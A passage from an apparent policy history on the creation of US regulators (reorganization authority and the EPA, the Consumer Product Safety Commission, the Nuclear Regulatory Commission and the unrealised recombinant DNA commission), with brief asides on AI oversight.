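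These drawbacks are real, but comparing the plan with a well-designed single law would be unfair because Congress had no such law ready in 1970. The realistic alternative was to give the new powers to several existing departments, some of which had reasons to use them cautiously.

### Why a President can no longer do this

Congress first gave a President reorganization authority in 1932, at Herbert Hoover's request. Presidents submitted more than 100 plans up to 1980, and most took effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025). Many made small changes, but others created the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare in 1953 and the Federal Emergency Management Agency in 1978.

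Congress always granted reorganization authority for a limited time, and the latest grant expired in 1981, before the Supreme Court heard a case about a different use of the legislative veto. Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a former student from Kenya, to remain in the United States, and the House had voted to overrule them. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court held that Congress could change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the President.

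The decision raised doubts about every agency a President had created under the old procedure, including the EPA. In 1984 Congress passed a law ratifying all the earlier plans, so the EPA is now authorized by an act of Congress.

Congress also changed the procedure that year. A plan would now take effect only if both chambers passed a joint resolution approving it and the President signed the resolution. Special rules limited committee delay and floor debate, so a plan would still have had an easier path than an ordinary bill. But plans would no longer take effect if Congress did nothing, as they did in 1970.

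No President used the new version of the reorganization law, which Ronald Reagan signed on November 8, 1984, and which expired on December 31. Plans had to be submitted while Congress was in session, and the Senate had already adjourned for the year. Even if Congress revived the 1984 text unchanged, a President could not use it to create an agency the way Nixon created the EPA, because it bars any plan that creates an agency outside the existing departments and independent agencies, or that gives an agency a function the law does not already authorize.

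### Attempts to bring the authority back

Later Presidents asked for authority to reorganize agencies, without success. In 2004 the House approved a permanent version for intelligence agencies, but House and Senate negotiators removed it. In 2012 Barack Obama sought the authority to merge six trade and business agencies. At a Senate hearing, the committee's senior Republican was skeptical because Congress had recently managed large reorganizations itself, including the Department of Homeland Security. An administration witness replied that it had taken a crisis for Congress to do so.

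In February 2025, Republicans in both chambers introduced the *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025*, which would renew the authority through the end of 2026. Government Executive's *Bill to fast track approval of Trump and Musk agency cuts* (2025) reported that a House committee approved it in March, 23 to 20 along party lines. Under the bill, Congress would have to vote on each plan within 90 days, and senators could not filibuster a plan. The committee formally sent the bill to the full House on January 27, 2026. The tracking site Congress Docket showed no House vote as of June.

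The sponsors wrote the bill to shrink the government. A plan under the bill could abolish enforcement functions and programs that Congress had created, but could not produce a net increase in federal employees or spending. The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as letting a President create new departments, but the text is less clear because it keeps a reworded ban on new bodies outside existing ones. The bill also keeps the rule against giving an agency functions that no law authorizes, so a President could not use it to start licensing frontier AI models.

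In June 2025, Senate Republicans tried a broader approach through a provision in their budget bill. FEDweek's *Federal Workplace Provisions in Key Bill Face Procedural Hurdle in Senate* reported that it would have let Presidents reorganize agencies for ten years without the role Congress had in earlier versions. Government Executive's *Most fed-targeting provisions in Senate reconciliation bill don't pass Byrd muster* (2025) reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that the provision did not qualify for the budget procedure and would need 60 votes.

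President Donald Trump's administration has moved work between departments anyway. By July 2026 the Education Department had signed 14 agreements to shift at least 148 programs and functions to six other departments (Klein 2026, *New GOP Bills Would Permanently Shift Ed. Dept. Programs to Other Agencies*). The Secretary of Education keeps the final say under those agreements because Congress gave her the legal responsibility. Like CAISI, the receiving departments gain work but no new legal powers.

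House Republicans introduced ten bills that month to make many of the education transfers permanent. Higher Ed Dive's *10 bills introduced to codify outsourcing of federal education programs* (2026) noted that the bills would transfer the legal duties as well as the daily work. Nixon's plan had done the same for pollution control without either chamber voting to approve it. The education bills would have to pass both chambers and would need Democratic support in the Senate.

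## The Consumer Product Safety Commission, 1972

Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in October 1972 to regulate household goods such as toys, heaters and lawn mowers. A temporary study commission had made the case for a regulator, after spending two years collecting evidence, and had given Congress a draft bill. No single disaster led to the law. Household products mostly hurt people one at a time, and few of the injuries made national news.

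### One law for each product

From 1953 Congress dealt with household hazards one by one, usually after deaths. The first law, on flammable fabrics, came after sweaters caught fire and killed the women wearing them. A 1956 law required refrigerator doors that a trapped child could push open. Congress required warning labels for household poisons in 1960 and restricted dangerous toys later in the decade. Kelman (1974) notes in *Regulation by the numbers* that most of these laws date from the consumer movement of the late 1960s.

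In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which gave that movement its best-known argument, Ralph Nader wrote that carmakers blamed drivers for injuries that safer design could have prevented. Congress passed a car safety law in 1966. Makers of household goods also tended to assume that an injured customer had misused the product.

The separate laws did not cover most products. As many as four departments or agencies could share responsibility for one category of goods, and none had general power to ban a dangerous product or order a recall. Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington, who chaired the Commerce Committee, called its record "hit and miss".

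### The National Commission on Product Safety

In November 1967 Congress passed a resolution by Magnuson and Norris Cotton of New Hampshire, the committee's senior Republican, to create the National Commission on Product Safety. Congress asked the commission to identify unreasonably dangerous household products and assess how well industry standards and existing law protected people from them. President Lyndon Johnson appointed the seven members in March 1968. Arnold Elkind, a New York lawyer, was chairman. The other members included the head of the Sears testing laboratories and Michael Pertschuk, the chief counsel of Magnuson's committee.

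The National Commission held 22 days of hearings, many of them about industry self-regulation, according to the history *Governing Safety*. The commission concluded that voluntary standards were weak because manufacturers had to agree on them, so the least careful company could hold back the rest. A company that spent more on safety could lose sales to one that did not, and antitrust law discouraged competitors from agreeing to remove a hazard. Some manufacturers therefore had reason to want federal rules, especially ones that replaced conflicting state rules.

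The Senate Committee on Commerce's *National Commission on Product Safety* (1970), the record of a hearing that June, reprints the commission's main findings. The commission estimated that incidents connected with consumer products injured 20 million Americans at home each year, permanently disabled 110,000 and killed 30,000. It said the cost might exceed $5.5 billion a year.

It also named 16 categories that included unreasonably dangerous models. Glass doors and panels injured about 150,000 people a year, and safety glass would have prevented most of those injuries. Power mowers injured another 140,000. Small children were severely burned when they tipped over steam vaporizers, which heated water to about 180 degrees. Some furniture polish was the color of a soft drink and came in an ordinary screw-cap bottle, though it could kill a child who drank it.

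A study commission can have a draft law ready before the opportunity to pass it comes, much as Kingdon recommends. Pertschuk's membership linked the National Commission directly to the committee that would handle the bill, and Magnuson planned to introduce the draft within hours of the hearing. The commission's interim advice had already led to a toy safety law in 1969, and some companies removed hazards after the commission raised them in public.

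Product safety still lacked urgency. Elkind told the senators that it was easy to "shove under the rug" because most Americans expected accidents to happen to someone else. Congress took another 28 months to pass the law. The whole process lasted five years, about as long as the 1938 drug law took.

### How sound the estimates were

The National Commission admitted that its injury data were "far from satisfactory". Its main sources included the federal National Health Survey, which asked households about illness and injury. It supplemented the survey with insurance claims, doctors' reports, and a trial system that let hospitals near Washington and Memphis enter cases by touch-tone telephone. None of these methods could reliably show whether a product had caused an injury or was merely involved in it.

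Hugh Ray, the member from Sears, made this objection in a separate statement. He supported a federal role but pointed out that stairs, floors, windows and doors ranked high among the sources of the 20 million injuries, and that falls accounted for about a third of all accidents. A new standard for household goods would not prevent many of those falls. Sidney Margolius, a newspaper columnist on the commission, replied that better ladders and fixtures would prevent some falls, and that Congress should not wait for more statistics.

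The death figure also looks high as a measure of dangerous products. Time reported that accidents killed 107,000 Americans in one year in the mid-1960s, about 49,000 of them in car accidents. The National Commission's 30,000 would be about half of the remaining deaths. In the same period, the National Safety Council estimated that all accidents at home killed just under 30,000 people a year. The National Commission probably counted nearly every fatal accident in the home, even though its definition of consumer products excluded medicines, firearms and several other causes of death.

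When Magnuson asked how many injuries and deaths a new law could prevent, Elkind gave a more useful number, 10 to 20 percent. At 15 percent, the law would save about 4,500 lives and $825 million a year. That percentage was also a rough guess, but Elkind expected the agency to cost only $10 million a year once established. The benefits could have been far smaller than he thought and still have exceeded the agency's budget, though not necessarily manufacturers' redesign costs.

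Later data supported Ray's view that better information was needed. The CPSC inherited a permanent system for collecting injury cases from hospital emergency rooms. Its first national ranking of products by injury, in 1973, put bicycles first and stairs second.

### A department or an independent commission

President Richard Nixon's administration agreed that the government needed more power over dangerous products but wanted to give it to the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). HEW already contained the FDA, which enforced the laws on toys and household chemicals. Using the FDA would have avoided the expense of a new agency and another division of responsibility.

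The National Commission had recommended an independent agency. It argued that safety programs inside large departments usually lost out to other programs for money and staff, and that their officials were often timid about enforcement. Some of the toys that had prompted the 1969 law were still on sale a year later. The National Commission also argued that an independent agency would be more visible, and thought its own hearings had shown how much publicity could achieve.

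Industry did not unite behind the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. In August 1969 Underwriters' Laboratories, a private testing organization, informally asked more than 50 industry officials who should carry out 14 possible safety functions. The officials preferred an independent agency for 12 of them, although nobody could yet tell them what such an agency would be like.

Magnuson and Cotton, the leaders of the Senate committee, both saw problems with an independent agency. Magnuson said that independent agencies sometimes became captives of the industries they regulated. To guard against this, the National Commission proposed a Consumer Safety Advocate, modeled on the Swedish ombudsman, who would work inside the agency and could challenge its decisions in court. Cotton doubted that any new agency could take over all of product safety, because the Treasury and Commerce departments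 would keep some of the work. He also expected that Congress would not pay for enough staff.

In 1972 the Senate passed a broader bill than the National Commission had proposed. It would have moved the FDA's work on food, drugs and cosmetics into the new agency, a change drug companies opposed. The Senate Government Operations Committee and the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare held separate hearings that spring, recorded in *Consumer safety act of 1972* (1972) and *The Consumer Safety Act of 1972* (1972). The final law followed the House version, which left the FDA in HEW and created a five-member commission for other household products.

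This compromise gave supporters their independent regulator without breaking up the FDA. Party politics probably helped too, since Democrats controlled both chambers and had little reason to give new powers to a member of Nixon's cabinet. In his *Statement by the President on His Decision To Sign 37 Bills* (1972), Nixon said he was "pleased to sign" the act and described it as the outgrowth of a proposal.

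Congress dropped the Consumer Safety Advocate. A separate bill failed in the Senate the same month; it would have created an agency to represent consumers before other regulators. Nader (1972), in *Nixon and Big Business Block Consumer Bills*, blamed lobbying by the White House and business. He had advocated for the bill, but the two outcomes still suggest that Congress was more willing to regulate toys and mowers than to let a consumer agency challenge the rest of the government.

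### What the 1972 act allowed

In the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), Congress gave the five commissioners seven-year terms and allowed no more than three from one party. The President could remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. The CPSC had to send Congress a copy of any budget request at the same time it sent the request to the White House, so a President could not reduce the request without Congress knowing.

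The act covered almost anything that people used at home, at school or for recreation. The main exceptions were goods under other laws, such as food, drugs, cars, pesticides, aircraft and boats, along with tobacco and firearms. The CPSC also took over four older laws and had to use the three on fabrics, hazardous substances and packaging, instead of the new act, wherever they were adequate:

| Law | Subject | Previous enforcers |
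|---|---|---|
| Flammable Fabrics Act, 1953 | Clothing and furnishings that burn easily | HEW, Commerce, Federal Trade Commission |
| Refrigerator Safety Act, 1956 | Doors that open from inside | Commerce, Federal Trade Commission |
| Federal Hazardous Substances Act, 1960 | Household chemicals and, later, toys | HEW |
| Poison Prevention Packaging Act, 1970 | Packaging that small children cannot easily open | Mainly HEW |

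Congress did not require premarket approval. Cotton had suggested it for appliances, but Elkind said that reviewing so many kinds of goods would cost too much. The National Commission's draft would have let the agency set testing rules for products with unfamiliar designs or materials, but Congress let the agency require only a notice and a description of them before sale.

To set a safety standard, the CPSC first had to publish a notice describing the risk. Outsiders had 30 days to submit an existing standard or offer to write one. If the CPSC accepted an offer, it generally had to wait for that draft, normally due 150 days after the notice, before developing its own. It then had to consider how the standard would affect the product's price and usefulness, and a court could reject the standard if substantial evidence did not support it. If no workable standard would protect people, the CPSC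 could ban the product.

The CPSC's powers over goods already on sale were easier to use. Manufacturers, distributors and retailers had to tell the CPSC immediately if they learned of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. After a hearing, the CPSC could order a company to warn the public and to repair the product, replace it or refund the price, whichever the company chose. In an emergency, the agency could ask a federal court to have the goods seized.

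Fines were $2,000 per violation, up to $500,000 for a related series of violations. A company usually had 30 days to comment before the CPSC published information identifying the company.

### From the 1981 limits to the 2008 act

The CPSC was slow to write standards and did not complete its first under the new act, for swimming pool slides, until 1976. Two years later, a federal appeals court struck down parts of it, including a requirement for warning signs, partly because of the weak injury data that Ray had complained about. The court noted that the risk of paralysis from a slide was about one in ten million and found too little evidence that the signs would work.

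President Ronald Reagan's budget office tried to abolish the CPSC in 1981. Congress kept it but cut its budget by about 30 percent and limited its powers. The CPSC now had to rely on a voluntary industry standard if that standard would adequately reduce the risk and most companies were likely to follow it. Before issuing a mandatory rule, it had to find that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs and that the rule was the least burdensome one that would work. Congress also made it harder for the CPSC to publish what companies reported about their own products.

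These limits were part of that year's large budget law, which Congress passed before the Senate restricted regulatory provisions in such bills.

The CPSC's budget stayed small for the next quarter century. In 1972 Congress had authorized up to $64 million for 1975. In 2007 the CPSC received about $63 million, although consumer prices had nearly quadrupled since 1975. Its staff had fallen from almost 1,000 in 1980 to about 400, including one full-time toy tester.

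In 2006 a four-year-old boy in Minneapolis died after swallowing a bracelet charm made almost entirely of lead. The next year companies recalled millions of toys, many of them made in China, because of lead paint. Nancy Nord, the commission's acting chairman, opposed parts of a Senate bill to strengthen the agency. Congress nevertheless passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in 2008, by 424 to 1 in the House and 89 to 3 in the Senate.

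The 2008 act set strict limits on lead in children's products and required independent laboratories to test those products before sale. It raised the maximum fine for a related series of violations to $15 million and created a public database of complaints. By 2010 the CPSC's budget had nearly doubled. Small manufacturers and sellers of used goods complained about the cost of complying, and in 2011 Congress relaxed some requirements.

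### Whether the lack of a crisis weakened the agency

The CPSC's history is some evidence that an agency needs a crisis to win political support. The commission's defenders had no famous disaster to point to when Reagan wanted to abolish it, and it recovered much of its strength only after frightened parents demanded action.

The CPSC had support in its early years. In May 1976 President Gerald Ford signed the Consumer Product Safety Commission Improvements Act, which extended the agency's powers. The CPSC survived the attempt to abolish it and still existed in 2025, when President Donald Trump dismissed three commissioners and his administration proposed moving its work into the Department of Health and Human Services, HEW's successor. Agencies with more dramatic beginnings have not always done better. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission after 28 years, and Reagan's budget cuts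 also hit the Environmental Protection Agency, which had opened at a peak of public concern.

The kind of hazard probably matters more than how the agency began. Product injuries are scattered, and victims often blame themselves, which helps explain both why no disaster produced the CPSC and why few voters defended its budget. The CPSC also has less power over companies than the FDA does, because most products can be sold without its approval. Drug companies agreed in 1992 to pay fees for faster FDA reviews, but a toaster manufacturer gains little from a better-funded CPSC.

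## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1974

In October 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and divided its work between two new agencies. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, promotion and weapons, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. No commercial reactor in the United States had suffered a major accident by then. The closest was in 1966, when two of 103 fuel assemblies melted in the Lake Erie breeder reactor that the AEC had approved despite its advisers' doubts. According to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), no radiation escaped from the plant.

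### How the dual mandate failed

In the 1960s utilities ordered many more reactors than the AEC's regulators could handle. The caseload grew sixfold while the regulatory staff grew by half, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. In 1969 the AEC had $9 million for regulating nuclear power and about $230 million for promoting it by developing civilian reactors, according to *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill.

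The new reactors were also much larger, which raised a safety problem. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so it can melt if a pipe breaks and the cooling water drains away. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that molten fuel might break through the containment building, which engineers had relied on to hold in any radiation. Safety now depended on emergency core cooling systems, which flood the reactor with water after a leak, but engineers had little experimental evidence that they would work. The AEC was building a reactor in Idaho to test them, but the project fell years behind schedule, partly because the agency moved money from safety research to breeder reactors.

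In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests of emergency cooling on an electrically heated model nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real reactor core. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break that had caused the leak. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not prove that emergency cooling systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which it was legally required to keep informed. In June 1971 it published interim cooling standards, hoping to settle the matter quickly.

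Critics soon learned of the tests. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, attacked the standards as vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had similar doubts. The AEC agreed to hold hearings, which began in early 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcripts. The public learned from the transcripts that the agency's experts disagreed about the standards, which the AEC then revised in small but important ways.

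Meanwhile the AEC had lost a lawsuit over the National Environmental Policy Act, brought by opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The agency had worried that full environmental reviews would delay new plants, so it planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and have its licensing boards consider environmental issues only if someone raised them.

In *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission could not sit back "like an umpire" and wait for objections. The judges said the commission's "crabbed interpretation" of the National Environmental Policy Act "makes a mockery of the Act." Longstreth and colleagues estimate that the ruling delayed pending licensing decisions by about two years.

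Two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory in California, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, also criticized the agency. In 1969 they claimed that radiation at the permitted level would cause 17,000 extra cancer cases a year if everyone in the country received it, and they later raised the number to 32,000. Most radiation specialists thought they were badly wrong, because nuclear plants released far less than the limit and nobody outside the plant boundary would receive the full dose. The AEC nevertheless proposed in 1971 to cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100. Many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits.

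The dispute over the cooling tests is much stronger evidence than the others that the dual mandate caused the trouble, because the AEC took money from safety research to build a new kind of reactor and withheld bad news while seeking support for it. The disputes over the environmental law and the cancer estimates are weaker evidence, because an agency with no promotional duties might also have read a vague new law narrowly, and the AEC was probably right about the estimates. Walker and Wellock, in the NRC's official history, add that the public disputes hid how often the AEC's regulators had imposed strict rules over the industry's protests.

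James Schlesinger, who became chairman of the AEC in August 1971, tried to change the agency's direction. He declined to appeal the Calvert Cliffs ruling. That October he told nuclear executives not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles." But contested license hearings continued to multiply, and in 1972 the AEC had to give up a planned nuclear waste site in Kansas after the state's geologist and other scientists showed it was unsuitable. Schlesinger left in early 1973 to run the Central Intelligence Agency.

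### What the oil embargo added

People had suggested separating the AEC's two roles since soon after the 1954 act, but neither Congress nor the White House had made it a priority. In 1971, President Richard Nixon proposed a Department of Natural Resources that would control policy and funding for the AEC's research but leave the AEC otherwise intact.

On June 29, 1973, Nixon proposed combining the AEC's laboratories with coal and other energy research from the Interior Department in a single research administration, and making the AEC's regulators a separate commission. This was before the Arab oil embargo began in October. But Nixon had attached the plan to a more controversial proposal, another attempt to create a natural resources department. On November 7, with fuel running short, he asked Congress in a televised address to consider the energy research agency first and on its own. The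 administration's new bill paired that agency with the nuclear commission.

The energy crisis also gave supporters of nuclear power a reason to want a separate regulator. They hoped that an agency that only regulated would license plants faster, while opponents hoped it would be stricter. Both groups could vote for the same bill because Congress did not have to decide which of them was right.

Energy policy probably explains why the law passed in 1974. In the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), budget officials advising President Gerald Ford listed energy research as the bill's first purpose and separating the promotion of nuclear power from the regulation of its safety as the second. The research agency also had a budget of about $4.2 billion, compared with $140 million for the regulator.

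Distrust of the AEC better explains what kind of regulator Congress created. The administration's bill would have kept the AEC's regulatory division almost unchanged under a new name. Environmental groups told the Senate Committee on Government Operations that the new commission needed more power, and the committee rewrote that part of the bill before approving it 10 to 0. Most of its changes survived in some form:

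| | Administration's bill, late 1973 | Senate committee's bill, June 1974 | Final act, October 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Nuclear Energy Commission | Nuclear Safety and Licensing Commission | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Sitting AEC commissioners | Would stay without a new Senate vote | Would need Senate confirmation | Needed Senate confirmation |
| Staff | One director over all regulation | Three equal directors | Three offices and an executive director |
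| Safety research | Mostly done by ERDA or contractors | Its own research office | Its own research office |
| Safety studies for citizen groups | None | On reasonable request | None |

Congress might well have split the AEC a few years later even without the oil embargo, since the proposal was ready and had few opponents. But it would have had little reason to create a second agency without the safety disputes, and could have given ERDA the whole AEC, including its regulators.

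Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and the NRC and ERDA opened on January 19, 1975. ERDA lasted less than three years before it became part of the new Department of Energy in October 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

### The powers and staff of the new commission

The NRC inherited the AEC's main powers under the 1954 Atomic Energy Act, including two-stage licensing. NRC inspectors could enter a plant and examine its records, and the commission could order changes or suspend a license. It could also fine a company, but only up to $5,000 per violation and $25,000 in any 30-day period, which was trivial compared with the cost of shutting down a reactor.

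The 1974 act gave the NRC new power to license some of the government's own demonstration reactors and long-term stores of radioactive waste. It required the commission to send Congress quarterly reports on abnormal events at nuclear facilities. It also required directors and responsible officers of nuclear companies to report serious safety defects. Those who knowingly failed to do so faced a civil penalty, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*.

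Almost all of the NRC's employees had worked for the AEC. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck 1983) counts 1,970 regulatory staff who moved to the new agency and 6,320 people who went to ERDA. The NRC's first chairman, the former astronaut William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner. The Senate committee had called the AEC's regulatory division "weak and undernourished", and Congress gave the NRC more money and independence. But the staff kept their old methods. They regulated equipment much more closely than they regulated the people who ran it, and they spent most of their effort on licensing new plants.

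Congress expected licensing to be the NRC's main job. The AEC predicted that the country would go from 43 reactors to 1,000 by 2000, when they would supply 60 percent of its electricity. The country had 104 reactors in 2000, and they supplied about 20 percent.

Two months after the NRC opened, a technician checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. That October the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, which the AEC had commissioned in 1972 to estimate the chance of a severe accident. Its executive summary described nuclear power as much less risky than fires or airplane crashes. Critics argued that the study's data did not support the comparison, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the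 summary.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. The control panel was confusing, and the operators did not realize that the reactor was losing water, so when the emergency cooling system came on as designed, they sharply reduced its flow. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation reached the public.

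Over the next few days, federal and company experts gave conflicting accounts of the danger. NRC Chairman Joseph Hendrie worried that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode, but later analysis showed there was too little oxygen for that. The governor advised pregnant women and families with small children to leave, and thousands of others left too. Hendrie told his fellow commissioners that he and the governor were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions."

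President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 and was harsh about the regulator as well as the plant's owner:

- The NRC was so absorbed in licensing that it neglected the safety of plants already running. The commission also found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top."
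- Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, the subject of the 1972 hearings, and paid much less attention to small leaks like the one at Three Mile Island.
- They had no reliable way to learn from experience. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut off the emergency water. Nobody made sure that the staff at Three Mile Island knew.
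- If a safety problem affected many plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license new plants without solving it.
- The five commissioners did not manage the staff well and were unsure of their own role.

The first finding matters to anyone who wants to separate a regulator from a promoter. Congress had removed the legal duty to promote nuclear power four years earlier, but the same people were still doing much the same work. Separation ended the competition for money and the pressure from above, but staff habits took longer to change.

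The Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the President could dismiss. A second inquiry, commissioned by the NRC from the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, also favored a single head. Carter kept the commission but strengthened its chairman. His Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980 made the chairman responsible for running the staff and put him in sole charge during an emergency. The full commission kept control of policy, rules and formal decisions on cases. Like Nixon's plan for the Environmental Protection Agency, Carter's plan took effect because neither chamber rejected it.

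The industry set up its own overseer, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in December 1979. The institute sends experienced engineers to inspect each plant and reports the results to the company's senior executives. It can't revoke a license, but utilities have a strong reason to pressure a careless member, since another bad accident could turn the public against all of them. The institute keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which probably makes employees more candid but prevents outsiders from checking the findings. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold the institute's reports from a public interest group.

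Congress did not create a new agency in response to Three Mile Island, the most serious accident in American commercial nuclear power. It already had a specialized regulator with broad powers, so it could demand that the NRC use those powers better. The NRC stopped issuing operating licenses until February 1980. It then put two resident inspectors at every plant, set stricter rules for training and emergency planning, and opened an office to study operating problems. In 1980 Congress raised the maximum fine to $100,000 per violation, and the NRC issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

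### The complaint that the commission made reactors too costly

In a 1981 survey, plant operators complained that the NRC's constant new orders and paperwork distracted them from running plants safely. New requirements could also force a company to redesign a reactor during construction. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to get from construction permit to operating license, while the second took thirteen, from 1974 to 1987.

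The NRC was only one cause of the rising costs. Licensing had slowed sharply under the AEC, and construction costs were climbing before Three Mile Island. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors by then because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing was expensive. In 2012, the NRC licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They opened in 2023 and 2024 at more than twice the planned cost, mainly because of construction problems and the bankruptcy of their designer, Westinghouse.

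Critics still have evidence of poor regulation. In 1994 several utilities paid the consulting firm Towers Perrin to study the NRC, and 41 percent of the plant employees it surveyed reported retribution for not doing what inspectors asked. The utilities had an interest in that finding, but the NRC's inspector general found the next year that inspectors did not clearly understand how to focus on the most important safety issues. In 1997, however, congressional auditors criticized the NRC for tolerating declining performance at some plants. The NRC responded to both complaints in 2000 with a new inspection system that gave more weight to measured performance and the size of each risk.

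In 2019 Congress told the NRC to prepare a new licensing process for advanced reactors. In 2024 it went further with the ADVANCE Act, which passed the Senate 88 to 2 and the House 393 to 13. The act lowered the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for reviews and made the NRC rewrite its mission statement to recognize the benefits of nuclear energy. Unlike the AEC, the NRC still has no duty to promote the industry, but Congress now expects it to consider the benefits lost by refusing or delaying a reactor as well as the danger of approving one.

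In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to change much faster. Executive Order 14300 required it to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider how it limits radiation exposure, and review all its rules and guidance and finish revising them by November 2026. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the commissioners.

By July 2026 the order had led to more than 25 rulemakings, according to Longstreth and colleagues, and the NRC was still carrying out the 2019 and 2024 laws. Longstreth and colleagues, who work for a group that promotes energy innovation, see some signs that the recent reforms are working. They support ending mandatory hearings and paying for license reviews from general taxes instead of application fees. But they warn that rewriting so many rules at once could slow the NRC just as it expects many new applications, and that people may stop trusting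 its judgments on safety.

The government has also partly departed from the division Congress made in 1974. The Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's promotional work, is authorizing some privately built test reactors itself under a pilot program. Trump's order requires the NRC to create a faster approval process for designs that the Energy or Defense Department has already tested.

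## The recombinant DNA commission that Congress did not create, 1977-1978

In July 1977 a Senate committee approved a bill for an independent commission to license laboratories that combined genes from different organisms. Biologists had already warned about the risks of this research and voluntarily postponed some of their experiments. The full Senate never voted on the bill, and the House never voted on its own milder versions. The government instead relied on conditions on research grants and, later, on laws that Congress had written for other purposes.

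### The hazards scientists feared

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA molecules and joining pieces from different sources. They put the new molecule into a living cell, which copies it as the cell multiplies. In the 1970s that cell was usually *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that grows easily in a laboratory. With the right gene, the bacterium might produce insulin. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, and some strains cause disease.

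*Trust in Science* explains that scientists worried most about adding to bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance, genes for bacterial toxins, or sequences from viruses that could cause cancer. An altered bacterium might infect a laboratory worker and spread. Boilers, medicines and airliners had killed people before Congress regulated them, but nobody had yet seen recombinant DNA hurt anyone. Singer (1977) pointed out in *Testimony/California State Legislature* that scientists were taking precautions though nobody had shown that the experiments could produce a dangerous organism.

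The public had larger fears. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes a 1975 *New York Times* article that linked the research to the idea of creating "armies of obedient slaves".

### From a moratorium to federal guidelines

In June 1973, scientists at a Gordon Research Conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risk. The Academy appointed a panel under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist. In July 1974 the panel published a letter asking researchers to put off two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the first kind would give bacteria resistance genes they did not already have, and the second would join animal virus genes to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria.

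About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that recombinant DNA research could go ahead under safeguards matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts complained that they were making public policy in private. *Germ Line Gene Editing* describes his first response, a bill to create a commission to study scientific breakthroughs, which passed the Senate in May 1976 but died in the House.

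The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned the Asilomar agreement into guidelines. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, issued them on June 23, 1976. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalls that many scientists resented his decision to hold a public hearing first.

The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, an isolated laboratory with low air pressure to keep organisms from drifting out. They also required weakened strains of *E. coli* that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers could not use DNA from certain dangerous microbes or deliberately release altered organisms.

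NIH could enforce these rules by withholding grants, and other federal agencies soon applied them to the research they funded. A company spending its own money could legally ignore them, although most companies chose to comply. Environmental Law Reporter's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1977) explains why existing statutes did not close the gap:

- The workplace safety law covered only "recognized hazards" and exempted state employers.
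- The Toxic Substances Control Act exempted substances made for scientific experiments.
- A public health law let the government control communicable diseases, but officials would first have had to conclude that the research might cause disease, which was the point in dispute.

In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that these laws could not cover all the research, even in combination.

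### The dispute in Cambridge

Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings on the plan. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* recounts how the city council imposed a temporary moratorium on P3 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in July 1976. The council also appointed a citizens' board with no gene researchers on it. After months of study, the board recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards, and the city adopted its own rules in early 1977.

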